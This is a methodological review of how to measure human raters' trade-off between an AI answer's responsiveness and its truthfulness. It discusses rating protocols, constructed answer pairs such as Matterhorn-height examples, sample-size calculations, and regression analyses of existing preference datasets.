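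A rater can often check whether a sentence is true without reading the rest of the answer, but its relevance depends on its role in the answer. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and the physician's answer ended with a sentence about treatment. That sentence doesn't address the question on its own, but it is a sensible addition at the end of the answer.

The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. A single sentence is less likely to contain an error than a whole answer, so raters have less to disagree about. When the physicians repeated six of their ratings at the end of the study, they agreed with themselves on correctness 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences, but six answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

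Rating answers sentence by sentence also seems to remove a bias against short answers. The physicians' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 for correctness when rated as a whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers took length as a sign of knowledge.

Rating six sentences individually took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for a whole answer. Ratings based on only three sentences were close to those based on six, which suggests that raters could check a random sample. To separate responsiveness from truth, though, the sample must always include the claim that answers the question. The long Matterhorn answer with the wrong height has four sentences, so a random choice of three would miss the height a quarter of the time.

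### How much checking to require

Raters who are allowed to skip fact-checking judge more as ordinary users do, and they cost less. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because it would have required a detailed comparison of each answer with its sources. For their "topical correctness" criterion, workers judged which answer "better answers the query", so it measured responsiveness despite its name. Without fact-checking, workers spent less than two minutes on each pair.

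Requiring raters to check facts brings perceived accuracy closer to actual accuracy. A rater who has looked up the Matterhorn's height and still picks the answer with 4,874 metres has knowingly chosen a wrong answer. But these labels reflect the preferences of people who know about the error, and most users don't know about it. Instructions should at least ask raters to record whether they checked, or checked and unchecked labels will be mixed in one dataset.

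### Five verdicts on every pair

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) is the fullest published example of separate verdicts. Its 2,205 comparisons cover English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. They are based on 125 English prompts, 20 of which were translated into the other six languages. Five models answered each prompt, which gave ten pairs of answers for each prompt.

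Fifteen raters at the data company Toloka answered five questions about each pair:

- **Relevance:** which answer better completes the user's request?
- **Naturalness:** which is more human-like?
- **Truthfulness:** which is more truthful?
- **Safety:** which is less harmful?
- **Overall quality:** which is best?

For each question, a rater chose answer A, answer B or a tie and wrote two or three sentences explaining the choice. Raters were instructed to judge each criterion independently and to check facts against reliable sources. The guidelines did not rank the criteria by importance. Each pair took 12 minutes on average, so the whole set took about 440 hours. At $25 an hour, each pair cost about $5.

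One prompt asked for the name of Chris Tucker's first film. Answer A gave *House Party 3* (1994). Answer B gave *Friday* (1995), then contradicted itself by naming *Panther* (1995) as his debut. The rater called the answers tied on relevance because both addressed the prompt, preferred A on truthfulness with a link to Wikipedia, and preferred A overall. Raters should keep the verdicts separate in this way, so that a false answer still gets credit for addressing the question. A stricter rater might have marked B down on relevance as well, since it names two different films as the first.

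This pair isn't crossed, so the rater could choose the truthful answer without giving up any responsiveness. Conflicts between criteria were uncommon. In 225 of the 2,205 comparisons, or 10.2%, one answer won on one specific criterion and the other answer won on another. Four specific criteria can conflict in six different pairings, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 225 conflicts were between relevance and truthfulness. Even if all of them were, about nine in ten ordinary pairs would not be crossed.

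Raters declared a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of comparisons, on relevance in 42.7%, and overall in 13.8%. Therefore, in at least 58.6% of comparisons (72.4 minus 13.8), they saw no difference in truthfulness but still picked an overall winner, and something else must have decided those choices. Models that judged the same pairs declared far fewer ties.

The label "tie" on truthfulness covers several cases. Some prompts leave little room for one answer to be more truthful than the other. One asked for a funny poem for Women's Day, and another asked how to comfort a friend whose dog had died. In other cases, both answers may have been right, both may have been equally wrong, or the rater may have missed an error.

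The share of ties also varied widely by language. The table includes the number of comparisons that raters rejected, which is the number of pairs collected minus the number published.

| Language | Published | Rejected | Ties on relevance | Ties on truthfulness | Ties overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 8 | 52.4% | 85.7% | 13.8% |
| Spanish | 86 | 114 | 29.1% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| French | 103 | 97 | 4.9% | 89.3% | 4.9% |
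| Norwegian | 174 | 26 | 64.9% | 69.0% | 10.9% |
| Hindi | 200 | 0 | 9.5% | 46.0% | 2.0% |
| Urdu | 200 | 0 | 41.5% | 43.5% | 33.5% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 0 | 23.0% | 28.0% | 16.5% |

Models may make more errors in Yoruba than in Spanish, but the raters also seem to have worked differently. French raters declared a tie on naturalness in 95.1% of comparisons and Spanish raters in 12.8%, although the same five models answered translations of the same 20 prompts. The answers themselves are unlikely to have differed that much.

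The rejections may matter more. Raters were to reject a pair if it needed special knowledge, checking would take over 15 minutes, the prompt was unclear, they didn't feel confident, or either model refused to respond. Spanish raters rejected more than half of their pairs, while raters in three other languages rejected none. If the Spanish raters dropped the pairs that were hardest to check, they would also have dropped many in which one answer contained a hard-to-find error. That could help explain why only one of the 86 remaining pairs had a winner on truthfulness.

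The rule about refusals removes another informative group of answers. Comparing a wrong answer with a refusal is the most direct way to learn whether raters prefer a wrong answer to no answer, but the dataset contains no refusals.

Only one rater labelled each pair, and a second person then reviewed the work, so Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't measure agreement between raters. We therefore can't tell from these labels how much of the variation between languages comes from the answers and how much from the raters.

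### How separate ratings go wrong

Even when raters answer a separate question about each quality, their overall impression of an answer can affect every rating. This is called the halo effect. A rater who notices that 4,874 metres is wrong may think less of the whole answer and give it a low score for relevance too.

Even a modest halo can ruin an estimate of the trade-off weight. Suppose a rater's choices follow the weights w_R = 2 and w_T = 1, and an analyst correctly infers w_R from the choices between the right height and the true location. The rater picks the right height over the wrong height 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. These two answers are equally responsive, but because of the halo the rater records a responsiveness of 0.5 for the wrong height instead of 1. The analyst then sees ΔR = 0.5 and ΔT = 1 and solves

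2·0.5 + w_T·1 = 1

which gives w_T = 0. The rater appears not to care about truth at all, because the recorded difference in responsiveness has absorbed the whole effect.

Raters may also treat two criteria as synonyms, or let the order of the answers or questions influence them, and each of these problems produces a different pattern in the ratings.

| Fault | Trace in the labels | How to test for it |
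|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | A false answer loses on every criterion, even naturalness | Include pairs that differ only in one fact |
| Criteria read as synonyms | A false answer loses on relevance but not on naturalness | Use the same pairs, and read the reasons given for relevance |
| Order of answers | The first answer wins too often | Show some pairs both ways round |
| Order of questions | Relevance verdicts change when the truth question comes first | Vary the order between raters |

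A high correlation between two criteria is weaker evidence that raters confuse them, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Gienapp and colleagues found correlations between criteria of 0.18 to 0.57, and took the generally low values to mean that workers could tell the criteria apart. The highest correlation was between covering more aspects of a topic and explaining things in more detail. Workers may have confused the two, or longer answers may really do both. Pairs of answers that differ in only one known respect avoid this ambiguity, because any other difference that raters report must come from the raters.

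The order in which raters see the answers also needs care. Raters in *PRIMEAPE* preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. They may have favoured whichever answer came first, or the better models may have come first more often. Each rater saw a pair in only one order, so the labels fit both explanations.

Dsouza and Kovatchev could separate the effect of order from the quality of the answers because students also scored the answers alone. In pairs, students preferred the first answer by 43% to 37%. But the first answers were probably just better, since 23% of them had received the top mark when seen alone, compared with 16% of the others. Gienapp and colleagues had workers judge 377 pairs in both orders and found that agreement was almost the same within each order as across the two, which also suggests that order had little influence.

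### A model instruction

The wording below is for researchers who want to estimate a trade-off weight. Raters judge responsiveness before they look anything up, so that errors they find later can't affect that judgment. They make the overall choice last, so that anyone who prefers a less accurate answer knows it is less accurate. The resulting weights describe informed raters. To learn about ordinary users, researchers can ask a second group to make only the overall choice, without checking anything.

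> Read the conversation and both answers, and note what the user wants to know and how exact the answer needs to be. **First, judge responsiveness.** Assume that everything in both answers is true, and decide whether each answer would give the user all, part or none of what they asked for. If none, note what it does instead: declines, asks for clarification, says the question has no answer, meets the need in another way, or answers a different question. Do not change these verdicts later. **Second, judge truth.** Check the facts in reliable sources for up to 15 minutes. For each answer, mark the part that answers the question as true, false, missing or "could not tell". Then list any other false statements, and flag those that could cause harm. **Third, choose the answer you would rather receive, knowing what you now know: A, B or no preference.** You decide how much each quality matters.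 Give a one-sentence reason for each verdict. Keep pairs that contain a refusal or that you could not fully check.

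## Building answer pairs that set the two qualities against each other

Ordinary preference data contains few pairs in which one answer is more responsive and the other more truthful, so researchers who want to measure the trade-off do better to write such pairs themselves. Doing so also lets them keep the two answers alike in every other way.

### The procedure

1. Choose open questions whose answers anyone can look up. Yes-or-no questions work badly, because a rater who learns that "yes" is false also learns that the right answer is "no".
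2. Write four answers to each question. Two address it, one truly and one falsely, and two address a neighbouring question, again one truly and one falsely. Add an "I don't know" to study abstention.
3. Match the answers in length, tone and format, including how certain they sound.
4. Ask people who will not rate the pairs to check both qualities. Some look up the facts, while others judge responsiveness as if every answer were true. Discard any answer on which the checkers disagree.
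5. Show each rater a question only once. Someone who sees 4,478 metres in one pair and 4,874 in another will realise that one figure is wrong. Put the two answers in random order, and the questions too.
6. Decide whether to tell raters which answers are false.
7. Let raters declare a tie. Without that option, a 50% result could mean that half of them prefer each answer or that nobody has a preference.

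For "How tall is the Matterhorn?", the set might look like this:

| Name | Answer | Responsive | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right height | "The Matterhorn's summit stands 4,478 metres above sea level." | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong height | "The Matterhorn's summit stands 4,874 metres above sea level." | 1 | 0 |
| Right date | "The Matterhorn's summit was first reached in July 1865." | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong date | "The Matterhorn's summit was first reached in July 1856." | 0 | 0 |
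| Don't know | "I don't know how high the Matterhorn's summit is." | 0 | no claim |

Each answer has nine words, and each false answer is the true one with two digits swapped. The wrong height and the right date form a crossed pair. So do the wrong height and "I don't know", if we count an abstention as true.

The first four sentences can also be used as answers to a second question, "When did climbers first reach the top of the Matterhorn?" Only the sentences that give dates are responsive to this question. Averaging over both questions cancels out any general preference for one of the sentences, and any feeling that an error of 396 metres is worse than an error of nine years.

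### Keeping everything else equal

If the answers in a pair differ in some other feature, that feature can affect choices as much as the qualities under study. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer used lists or similar formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for technical jargon was 54.4%.

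Those answers may have been better in other ways, so Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs that isolate one feature. A language model rewrites an answer to add the feature, for example jargon, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so that any side effect of rewriting, such as smoother prose, is present in both. On these pairs, five features, including list formatting and jargon, had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices, −0.12 on average. Existing data had therefore been misleading about at least some of these features.

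The same method can produce a long answer with one planted error and a matching answer without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three judgments per pair and kept the majority verdict. For estimating a trade-off weight, it is better to keep the individual votes, because a 2–1 split and a unanimous choice produce the same majority verdict.

Pairs with an off-question answer can follow the method used in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built to test language models as judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. For each of 134 pairs, they found two similar but distinct instructions, then paired a weaker model's answer to the first with a polished answer to the second, usually from a stronger model. The polished answer reads well but does not follow the first instruction. Experts agreed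 on the better answer in 94% of LLMBar's pairs, compared with 63% and 66% agreement between annotators in two earlier datasets.

A 2023 version of GPT-4 picked the right answer in 93.5% of the 100 pairs that Zeng and colleagues adapted from existing data, but in only 64.2% of the pairs with a neighbouring instruction. Its accuracy on the neighbouring-instruction pairs rose to 78.7% when the prompt included explicit rules, such as prioritising whether an answer "honestly executes the instruction".

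Two design choices in LLMBar would spoil a measurement of the trade-off weight. Its off-question answers are deliberately better written than the answers they are paired with, so style and responsiveness vary together. Zeng and colleagues also discarded most of the candidate pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly, because they wanted hard cases. An error rate on pairs selected this way can't be carried over to other pairs, so a study of how raters choose needs pairs selected without regard to any person's or model's choices.

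Convincing false answers are hard to write. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect, most were either correct or obviously wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked each true answer by hand, then had a model write a false counterpart. They compared each false answer with a reference and kept it only if two other models also agreed that it did not imply the true answer.

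### Telling raters which answer is false

Telling raters which answer is false ensures that they don't miss the error, if they believe the label. But the label also draws their attention to truth, and chatbot users rarely see such labels.

A good compromise is to show fact-check labels to a random half of the raters. The labels should have the same form on every answer, for example "Checked: true", "Checked: false" or "Makes no factual claim", so that one answer doesn't look worse just because it has a warning sign.

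Before showing raters the pair, researchers should ask them whether they already know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they were free to decline. People with access to AI advice almost stopped declining, whether they had requested the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. The experimenters had designed the questions so that the advice was wrong. Participants with access to it were correct about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident. Raters who have just read two fluent answers may overestimate their knowledge in the same way.

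### How many judgments to collect

Suppose that raters prefer the wrong height to the right date 60% of the time. A study should have a good chance, conventionally 80%, of distinguishing this from an even split, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5%. If the true preference is p, the number of independent judgments it needs is

n = [(1.96·0.5 + 0.84·√(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.6, the expression in square brackets is (0.98 + 0.412)/0.1 = 13.92, and its square is about 194.

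Judgments by the same person are not independent, because someone who prefers a falsehood once is likely to do so again. If each rater makes m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments as it would if they were independent. With five judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, which raises the required number from 194 to about 350.

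| True preference | Independent judgments | Five per rater, correlation 0.2 | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,410 | 282 |
| 60% | 194 | 350 | 70 |
| 65% | 85 | 155 | 31 |
| 70% | 47 | 85 | 17 |

Collecting more judgments from each rater means recruiting fewer raters but needing more judgments in total. At 20 judgments per rater, the 60% case needs 47 raters and 940 judgments. Ties also increase the total because they don't favour either answer. If raters call ties as often as they did overall in PRIMEAPE, 13.8% of the time, getting 350 usable choices takes about 410 judgments, or five from each of 82 raters.

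Questions vary, as raters do, so if all 70 raters judge the same five questions, the result may hold only for those five. The same 350 judgments could instead cover 70 questions, with five judgments on each. The analysis can then allow for differences between raters and between questions, as Nahar and colleagues did in their statistical model.

### Does truth count only in responsive answers?

The weighted sum assumes that a step in truth matters equally in every answer. Raters might instead ignore truth in an answer that is beside the point. To test this, we can add a third term to the formula:

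P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_R·ΔR + w_T·ΔT + w_RT·Δ(R·T))

The product R·T is 1 only for an answer that is both responsive and true, so w_RT is the extra credit for having both qualities. The table gives the chance that each of three raters chooses the first answer. The first rater always counts truth (w_R = 2, w_T = 1, w_RT = 0). The second counts it only in responsive answers (2, 0, 1). The third gives credit only to answers with both qualities (0, 0, 1).

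| Pair | Always counts truth | Only in responsive answers | Only both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right height or wrong height | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Right date or wrong date | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong height or wrong date | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Wrong height or right date | 73% | 88% | 50% |

The choice between the two dates distinguishes the first rater from the others. The first rater prefers the correct date, while the others are indifferent because neither date gives the mountain's height. About 70 independent judgments on the heights and 70 on the dates are enough to distinguish 73% from 50%. If each rater gives five judgments, about 125 of each are needed. The crossed pair in the last row can't distinguish the raters on its own, because a rater who always counts truth would also choose the wrong height 88% of the time if w_R were 3 and w_T were 1.

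For this test, researchers need to tell raters which answers are false. Otherwise an even split on the dates could mean that few people know when climbers first reached the summit. An intermediate result, such as 60% for the dates and 73% for the heights, implies a positive w_RT under the logistic curve, but a different curve linking scores to choices could produce the same result without a positive w_RT.

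Labels produced by a known rule are a good first test of the analysis. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes pairs of answers to legal questions in which a fixed rule picked the winner. When the supplied documents were enough to answer the question, the rule compared the responses on whether they attempted an answer, then on support in the documents, correctness and completeness, in that order. The first difference decided the winner. When the documents were not enough, the rule preferred abstention to any attempt. An analysis that cannot recover this rule from its labels will not recover a subtler one from people's choices. The dataset keeps only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons because it excludes ties. A study of raters should keep ties, since the second and third raters would report a tie between the two dates.

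### Known falsehoods against admissions of ignorance

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) used a similar design in four experiments with 300 people. The first two compared a response containing false statements with a version that marked those statements as false. Participants preferred the unmarked version 61% of the time, and slightly less often when they also had to assess whether statements were true. Both versions made the same claims, so this was not a crossed pair, and participants may have disliked the marks themselves rather than the truth.

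The other two experiments are more relevant. Participants chose between a confident falsehood and a disclaimer admitting that the model did not know, and the researchers told them which answer was false. In one experiment, participants then had to verify a sentence, which gave them a reason to care about accuracy. Each person made five choices.

| Experiment | People | Choices | Chose the falsehood | Share | Log-odds |
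|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 71 | 355 | 247 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| Choice, then verification | 80 | 400 | 273 | 68.3% | 0.77 |

The two shares differ by 1.3 percentage points, and the margin of error is about nine points if each person's choices correlate at 0.2. Verifying a sentence therefore had no detectable effect.

The log-odds in the first row are ln(247/108) ≈ 0.83. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the gap between the scores of the falsehood and the disclaimer. If we count the disclaimer as true and assume that nothing else about the answers matters, the gap equals w_R − w_T, so responsiveness outweighs truth.

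As with any single crossed pair, the gap does not determine the trade-off weight, which could be anything from 0 to nearly 1. If we instead score the disclaimer midway between true and false, 0.83 equals w_R − 0.5·w_T, and truth could outweigh responsiveness.

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues treated each person's five choices as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Under that assumption, the 95% interval around 69.6% is 65% to 74%. If each person's choices have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the interval widens to 63% to 76%. Even if every participant had repeated one choice five times, leaving only 71 independent choices, the interval would be 59% to 80%, which still indicates a majority for the falsehood.

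The pooled share could still come from a divided population. If everyone had the same 69.6% chance of choosing the falsehood each time, about 12 of the 71 participants would choose it all five times. If each person always made the same choice, about 49 would. Reporting how many participants chose the falsehood zero, one, two, three, four or five times would show which description is closer. This matters to developers because a single trade-off weight describes nobody well if most people always choose the falsehood and the rest never do.

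The paper also contains reporting errors. A table that breaks down the first of these two experiments by gender reverses the labels used in the text, so on its own it shows a majority for the disclaimer. The abstract agrees with the text, so the error is more likely in the table. The tables for the second experiment add up to more than its 400 choices. These results need a recount from the original data before anyone relies on them.

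A more serious problem is that a disclaimer differs from a confident falsehood in length and tone as well as in responsiveness and truth. In the reward-model data, people chose list formatting 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a log-odds gap of 0.64. If style had an effect of that size here, it would leave a gap of only 0.19 for the two qualities, which alone would lead people to choose the falsehood 55% of the time. This comparison is only illustrative, since lists and disclaimers differ, but it shows why step 3 matters. A repeat of the experiment should use disclaimers that match the falsehoods, like the nine-word "I don't know" about the Matterhorn.

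Participants said they valued accuracy more, yet they usually chose the false answer. They may not know their own priorities, or they may have said what sounded respectable. Another possible explanation is that participants, unlike ordinary users, knew which answer was false because the researchers had told them. It could not deceive them, so they could choose it as the more interesting one to read without losing anything.

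There seems to be no published replication. Later studies of abstention used larger samples, but none combined a paired choice with a label marking which answer was false.

### How people react to "I don't know"

Nahar and colleagues had 599 people rate answers to 18 questions each, from a pool of 36 on topics such as health and law. Some answers were true and some were false. For most participants, two or four were refusals that read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same. Nobody told the participants which answers were false. On a five-point scale, their satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false ones and between 1.2 and 1.9 for refusals.

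Participants rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones (3.1 versus 3.9), so they had some sense of the difference. But 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale. They preferred an answer they thought might well be right to no answer, which is different from preferring one they knew was false.

False answers scored 0.83 points lower than true ones on perceived accuracy and 0.75 points lower on satisfaction, so satisfaction fell by about 0.9 points for each point of perceived accuracy lost. If it kept falling at that rate, an answer that people thought "not at all accurate" would score about 1.1 on satisfaction, slightly below the 1.2 that an unexplained refusal received. This rough calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, but it suggests that participants might have liked an obvious falsehood no better than a refusal. When asked directly whether they would rather get some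 answer than none, they were neutral on average, at 3.0 out of 5.

The wording and frequency of refusals also affected the ratings. When a participant saw two refusals, adding a reason such as "as I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction from 1.2 to 1.9. With four refusals, it rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, which could have been chance. An experiment with crossed pairs should therefore show every rater the same small number of refusals, all with the same wording.

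People show a similar dislike of refusals when they choose between pairs of real answers. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. A classifier that was right about 88% of the time sorted the answers by type. In a technical refusal, the model cites its own limits, such as a lack of current data. This type is the closest to "I don't know". In a technical disclaimer, the model mentions such a limit but tries to answer.

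| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Pasch found that a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and a technical disclaimer by 10, after controlling for the competing models and for features such as length. Pasch did not score whether the competing answers were true, so the penalty isn't evidence that users prefer falsehoods. If the other model answered correctly, a user could choose it over a refusal without giving up truthfulness.

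In Pasch's analysis, longer refusals on ethical grounds won more often, but length made no significant difference to technical refusals. Brevity is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disclaimers' unpopularity in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, although their tone still might.

When a model refuses for safety reasons, what it offers instead can matter a good deal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate responses to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without details that someone could act on reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Adding where to look to an "I don't know" might also improve how people see it, but the design should treat this as a separate version because it meets part of the asker's need.

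A preference label may also exaggerate how much abstention harms a product. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants rated a system that sometimes refused about as highly overall as one that never did. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs from 15 deployed models to measure how refusals affected what users did next, comparing cases where the same model refused one request and answered a nearly identical one. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other half showed no clear effect, and for one of these the estimate was positive because persistent users kept retrying the request.

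### Hedged answers

Hedged answers, such as "It may be 4,874 metres", fall between a confident falsehood and "I don't know". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedges affect people who work with an AI system over several turns. When hedges appeared on exactly the turns where the system was wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns hardly changed.

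Real systems can't identify their errors perfectly, so in another condition the system placed hedges using its own uncertainty. Of these hedges, 69% fell on errors. Acceptance of the errors it hedged fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct turns it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance. The differences in this condition were not statistically significant, so the pattern needs a larger test.

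Hedging one answer can change how accurate the other appears. If an answer with the wrong height is hedged and one with the right date is not, raters may choose the date because the height was hedged rather than because it was wrong. In the basic design, every answer should express the same degree of certainty. Researchers interested in hedging can write a hedged copy of each answer and estimate a separate weight for hedging. Experiments that deliberately vary assertiveness help show which errors raters notice.

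## Estimating the weights from preference data already collected

Writing matched pairs takes time, and people in an experiment may choose differently from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Researchers can instead use public datasets, which contain millions of judgments of ordinary answers. They can score those answers for responsiveness and truthfulness, then look for the weights that best explain the choices. Some teams found that truthfulness mattered most to raters and others found that it hardly mattered, and much of the disagreement comes from how they scored truthfulness.

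### Regressing choices on differences

For each pair, someone scores both answers on responsiveness, truthfulness and anything else that might sway a rater, such as length. Subtracting one answer's scores from the other's gives the differences ΔR, ΔT and ΔL. A logistic regression then finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_R·ΔR + w_T·ΔT + w_L·ΔL)

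Developers fit reward models in the same way, except that this formula has three adjustable numbers instead of billions.

The scores are on different scales, so analysts often divide each difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences spread. Each weight then measures how much a typical difference in that quality affects the choice. The size of a typical difference depends on the dataset, so if the answers hardly differ in truthfulness, its standardised weight will be small even for raters who care about it a lot.

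### Correlated qualities

Strong models tend to write answers that are both responsive and true, and weak models often write answers that are neither. If the answers in every pair differed as much in responsiveness as in truthfulness, as the right height and the false location do, the labels would determine only the sum of the two weights.

Real correlations are lower than 1, so a regression does produce two weights, but they are imprecise. If the differences in the two qualities have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of

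1 / (1 − ρ²)

This is exact for ordinary linear regression and a good approximation for logistic regression. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs that would be crossed if the differences followed bell curves.

| Correlation | Variance of each weight | Standard error | Crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.15 | 33% |
| 0.9 | × 5.3 | × 2.3 | 14% |

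If responsiveness and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.9, an analyst needs about 5.3 times as many pairs to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated data. When the regression overstates one weight, it usually understates the other. The variance of the sum of the two estimated weights is about half as large as with uncorrelated data, but the variance of their difference is ten times as large. Such data can show clearly that people like good answers but may not reveal whether they like them for being responsive or for being true.

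A regression can predict choices well and still have the wrong weights, because shifting weight between responsiveness and truthfulness hardly changes its predictions.

Some of the correlation can come from the definitions. HelpSteer's definition of correctness includes completeness, so its correctness scores would rise with responsiveness even if complete answers were no more accurate than incomplete ones.

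### Leaving out length

If raters like long answers and the analyst doesn't include length, its effect goes to whichever qualities are correlated with it. For truthfulness, the result is roughly

estimated w_T = w_T + w_L·b

where b is the average change in length that comes with one step in truthfulness, among pairs that differ equally in responsiveness. Suppose w_T is 0.2 and w_L is 0.5. If true answers tend to be longer, with b = 0.4, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.5·0.4 = 0.4, twice the real weight. But long answers also have more room for mistakes. If b is −0.4, the estimate is 0, and the raters seem indifferent to truth only because the true answers in this dataset happen to be short.

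Adding length to the regression removes this distortion, but the weight on responsiveness then measures how much it matters between answers of equal length. If one answer is longer because it covers a part of the question that the other ignores, the regression attributes some of the effect of responsiveness to length. Analysts should therefore report the weights both with and without length, since a large gap means that the conclusion depends on whether length is included.

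Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use the length-controlled Δ win rate. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) describes this as the difference in win rate between answers with positive and negative values of a feature, as predicted by a logistic regression that holds the other features constant. The 2026 paper applies the measure to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into many features. For one feature, fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing, the Δ win rate was about four percentage points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge than when people were.

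With automatic discovery, nobody has to guess in advance what raters care about. It is less promising for truth, because a feature that describes an answer's wording or style won't distinguish the right height of the Matterhorn from a wrong one with two digits swapped.

### Errors in the scores

Scorers make mistakes, and usually more of them about truth than about responsiveness. Suppose that raters give both qualities a weight of 1 and that the differences in the two qualities have a correlation of 0.5. The responsiveness scores are perfect, but random error makes up 30% of the variance in the truth scores. On the original scales, a linear regression then gives truth a weight of 0.64 and responsiveness a weight of 1.18. The errors make the truth scores a weaker predictor, so the regression shifts some of truth's weight to responsiveness, which is correlated with the real truth. Raters who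 value the two qualities equally then seem to care almost twice as much about responsiveness, and collecting more pairs doesn't remove this bias.

Errors in the truth scores can also inflate the estimated weight on truth. If a language model gives higher truth scores to answers in the confident tone that raters prefer, its scores will predict the raters' choices through tone. Chen and colleagues cite *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) among the evidence that human and model judges share several biases. An analyst should therefore have people check a sample of the truth scores against the facts and note the direction of the errors as well as their number.

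### Summaries and invented facts

Truth is easier to score in summaries than in most answers because the scorer can compare them with the original text, though strictly speaking this measures whether the text supports the summary. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that OpenAI's raters had compared. GPT-4 split each summary into single facts, then judged whether each fact matched the post and concerned its main subject. It also judged whether the summary served the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.

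Whenever one summary won against another, Hu and colleagues counted a win for each feature found only in the winner over each feature found only in the loser. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each feature's strength from these wins. In this model, a feature with strength p beats one with strength q with probability p/(p + q).

| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.0742 |
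| No off-topic facts | 0.0378 |
| No invented facts | 0.0377 |
| Many off-topic facts | 0.0100 |
| Many invented facts | 0.0067 |

Serving the same purpose, the closest feature here to responsiveness, ranked first. The importance of a quality depends on the gap between having it and lacking it, so the seventh-place rank of "no invented facts" doesn't show that truth was a minor concern. "No invented facts" beats "many invented facts" with a probability of 0.0377/0.0444, or 85%, and the equivalent figure for off-topic facts is 79%. By this measure, raters cared slightly more about accuracy than about staying on topic. No such figure exists for the summary's purpose, because the ranking included no feature for failing to match it.

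The method also credits every feature of a winning summary for the win, even if that feature didn't influence the choice. Invented facts may seem to lower a summary's chance of winning partly because they occur in summaries that are also badly written. A regression on differences might separate the effect of invented facts from that of bad writing.

### Answers to questions

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, applied similar features to answers. They used two datasets. In WebGPT, people compared model-written answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). The other, SHP-2, infers preferences from Reddit votes, and Oh and colleagues took its answers from a forum for academics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer addressed the core question, and checked its individual facts. The score for each feature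 was

τ = (C − D) / (C + D + E)

where C is the number of pairs in which people preferred the answer with more of the feature, D the number in which they preferred the one with less, and E the number in which both answers had the same amount.

| Feature | WebGPT | SHP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the core question | 0.362 | 0.248 |
| Length | 0.092 | 0.151 |
| Share of extra facts that help | 0.085 | 0.193 |
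| Share of potentially misleading facts | −0.002 | 0.089 |
| Share of facts that don't match the source | −0.139 | −0.074 |

Responsiveness ranks first in both datasets. The ranking runs from the most positive score to the most negative, which puts facts that don't match the source last. Their score on WebGPT is the second largest in absolute value, so mismatched facts influenced those choices more than length did.

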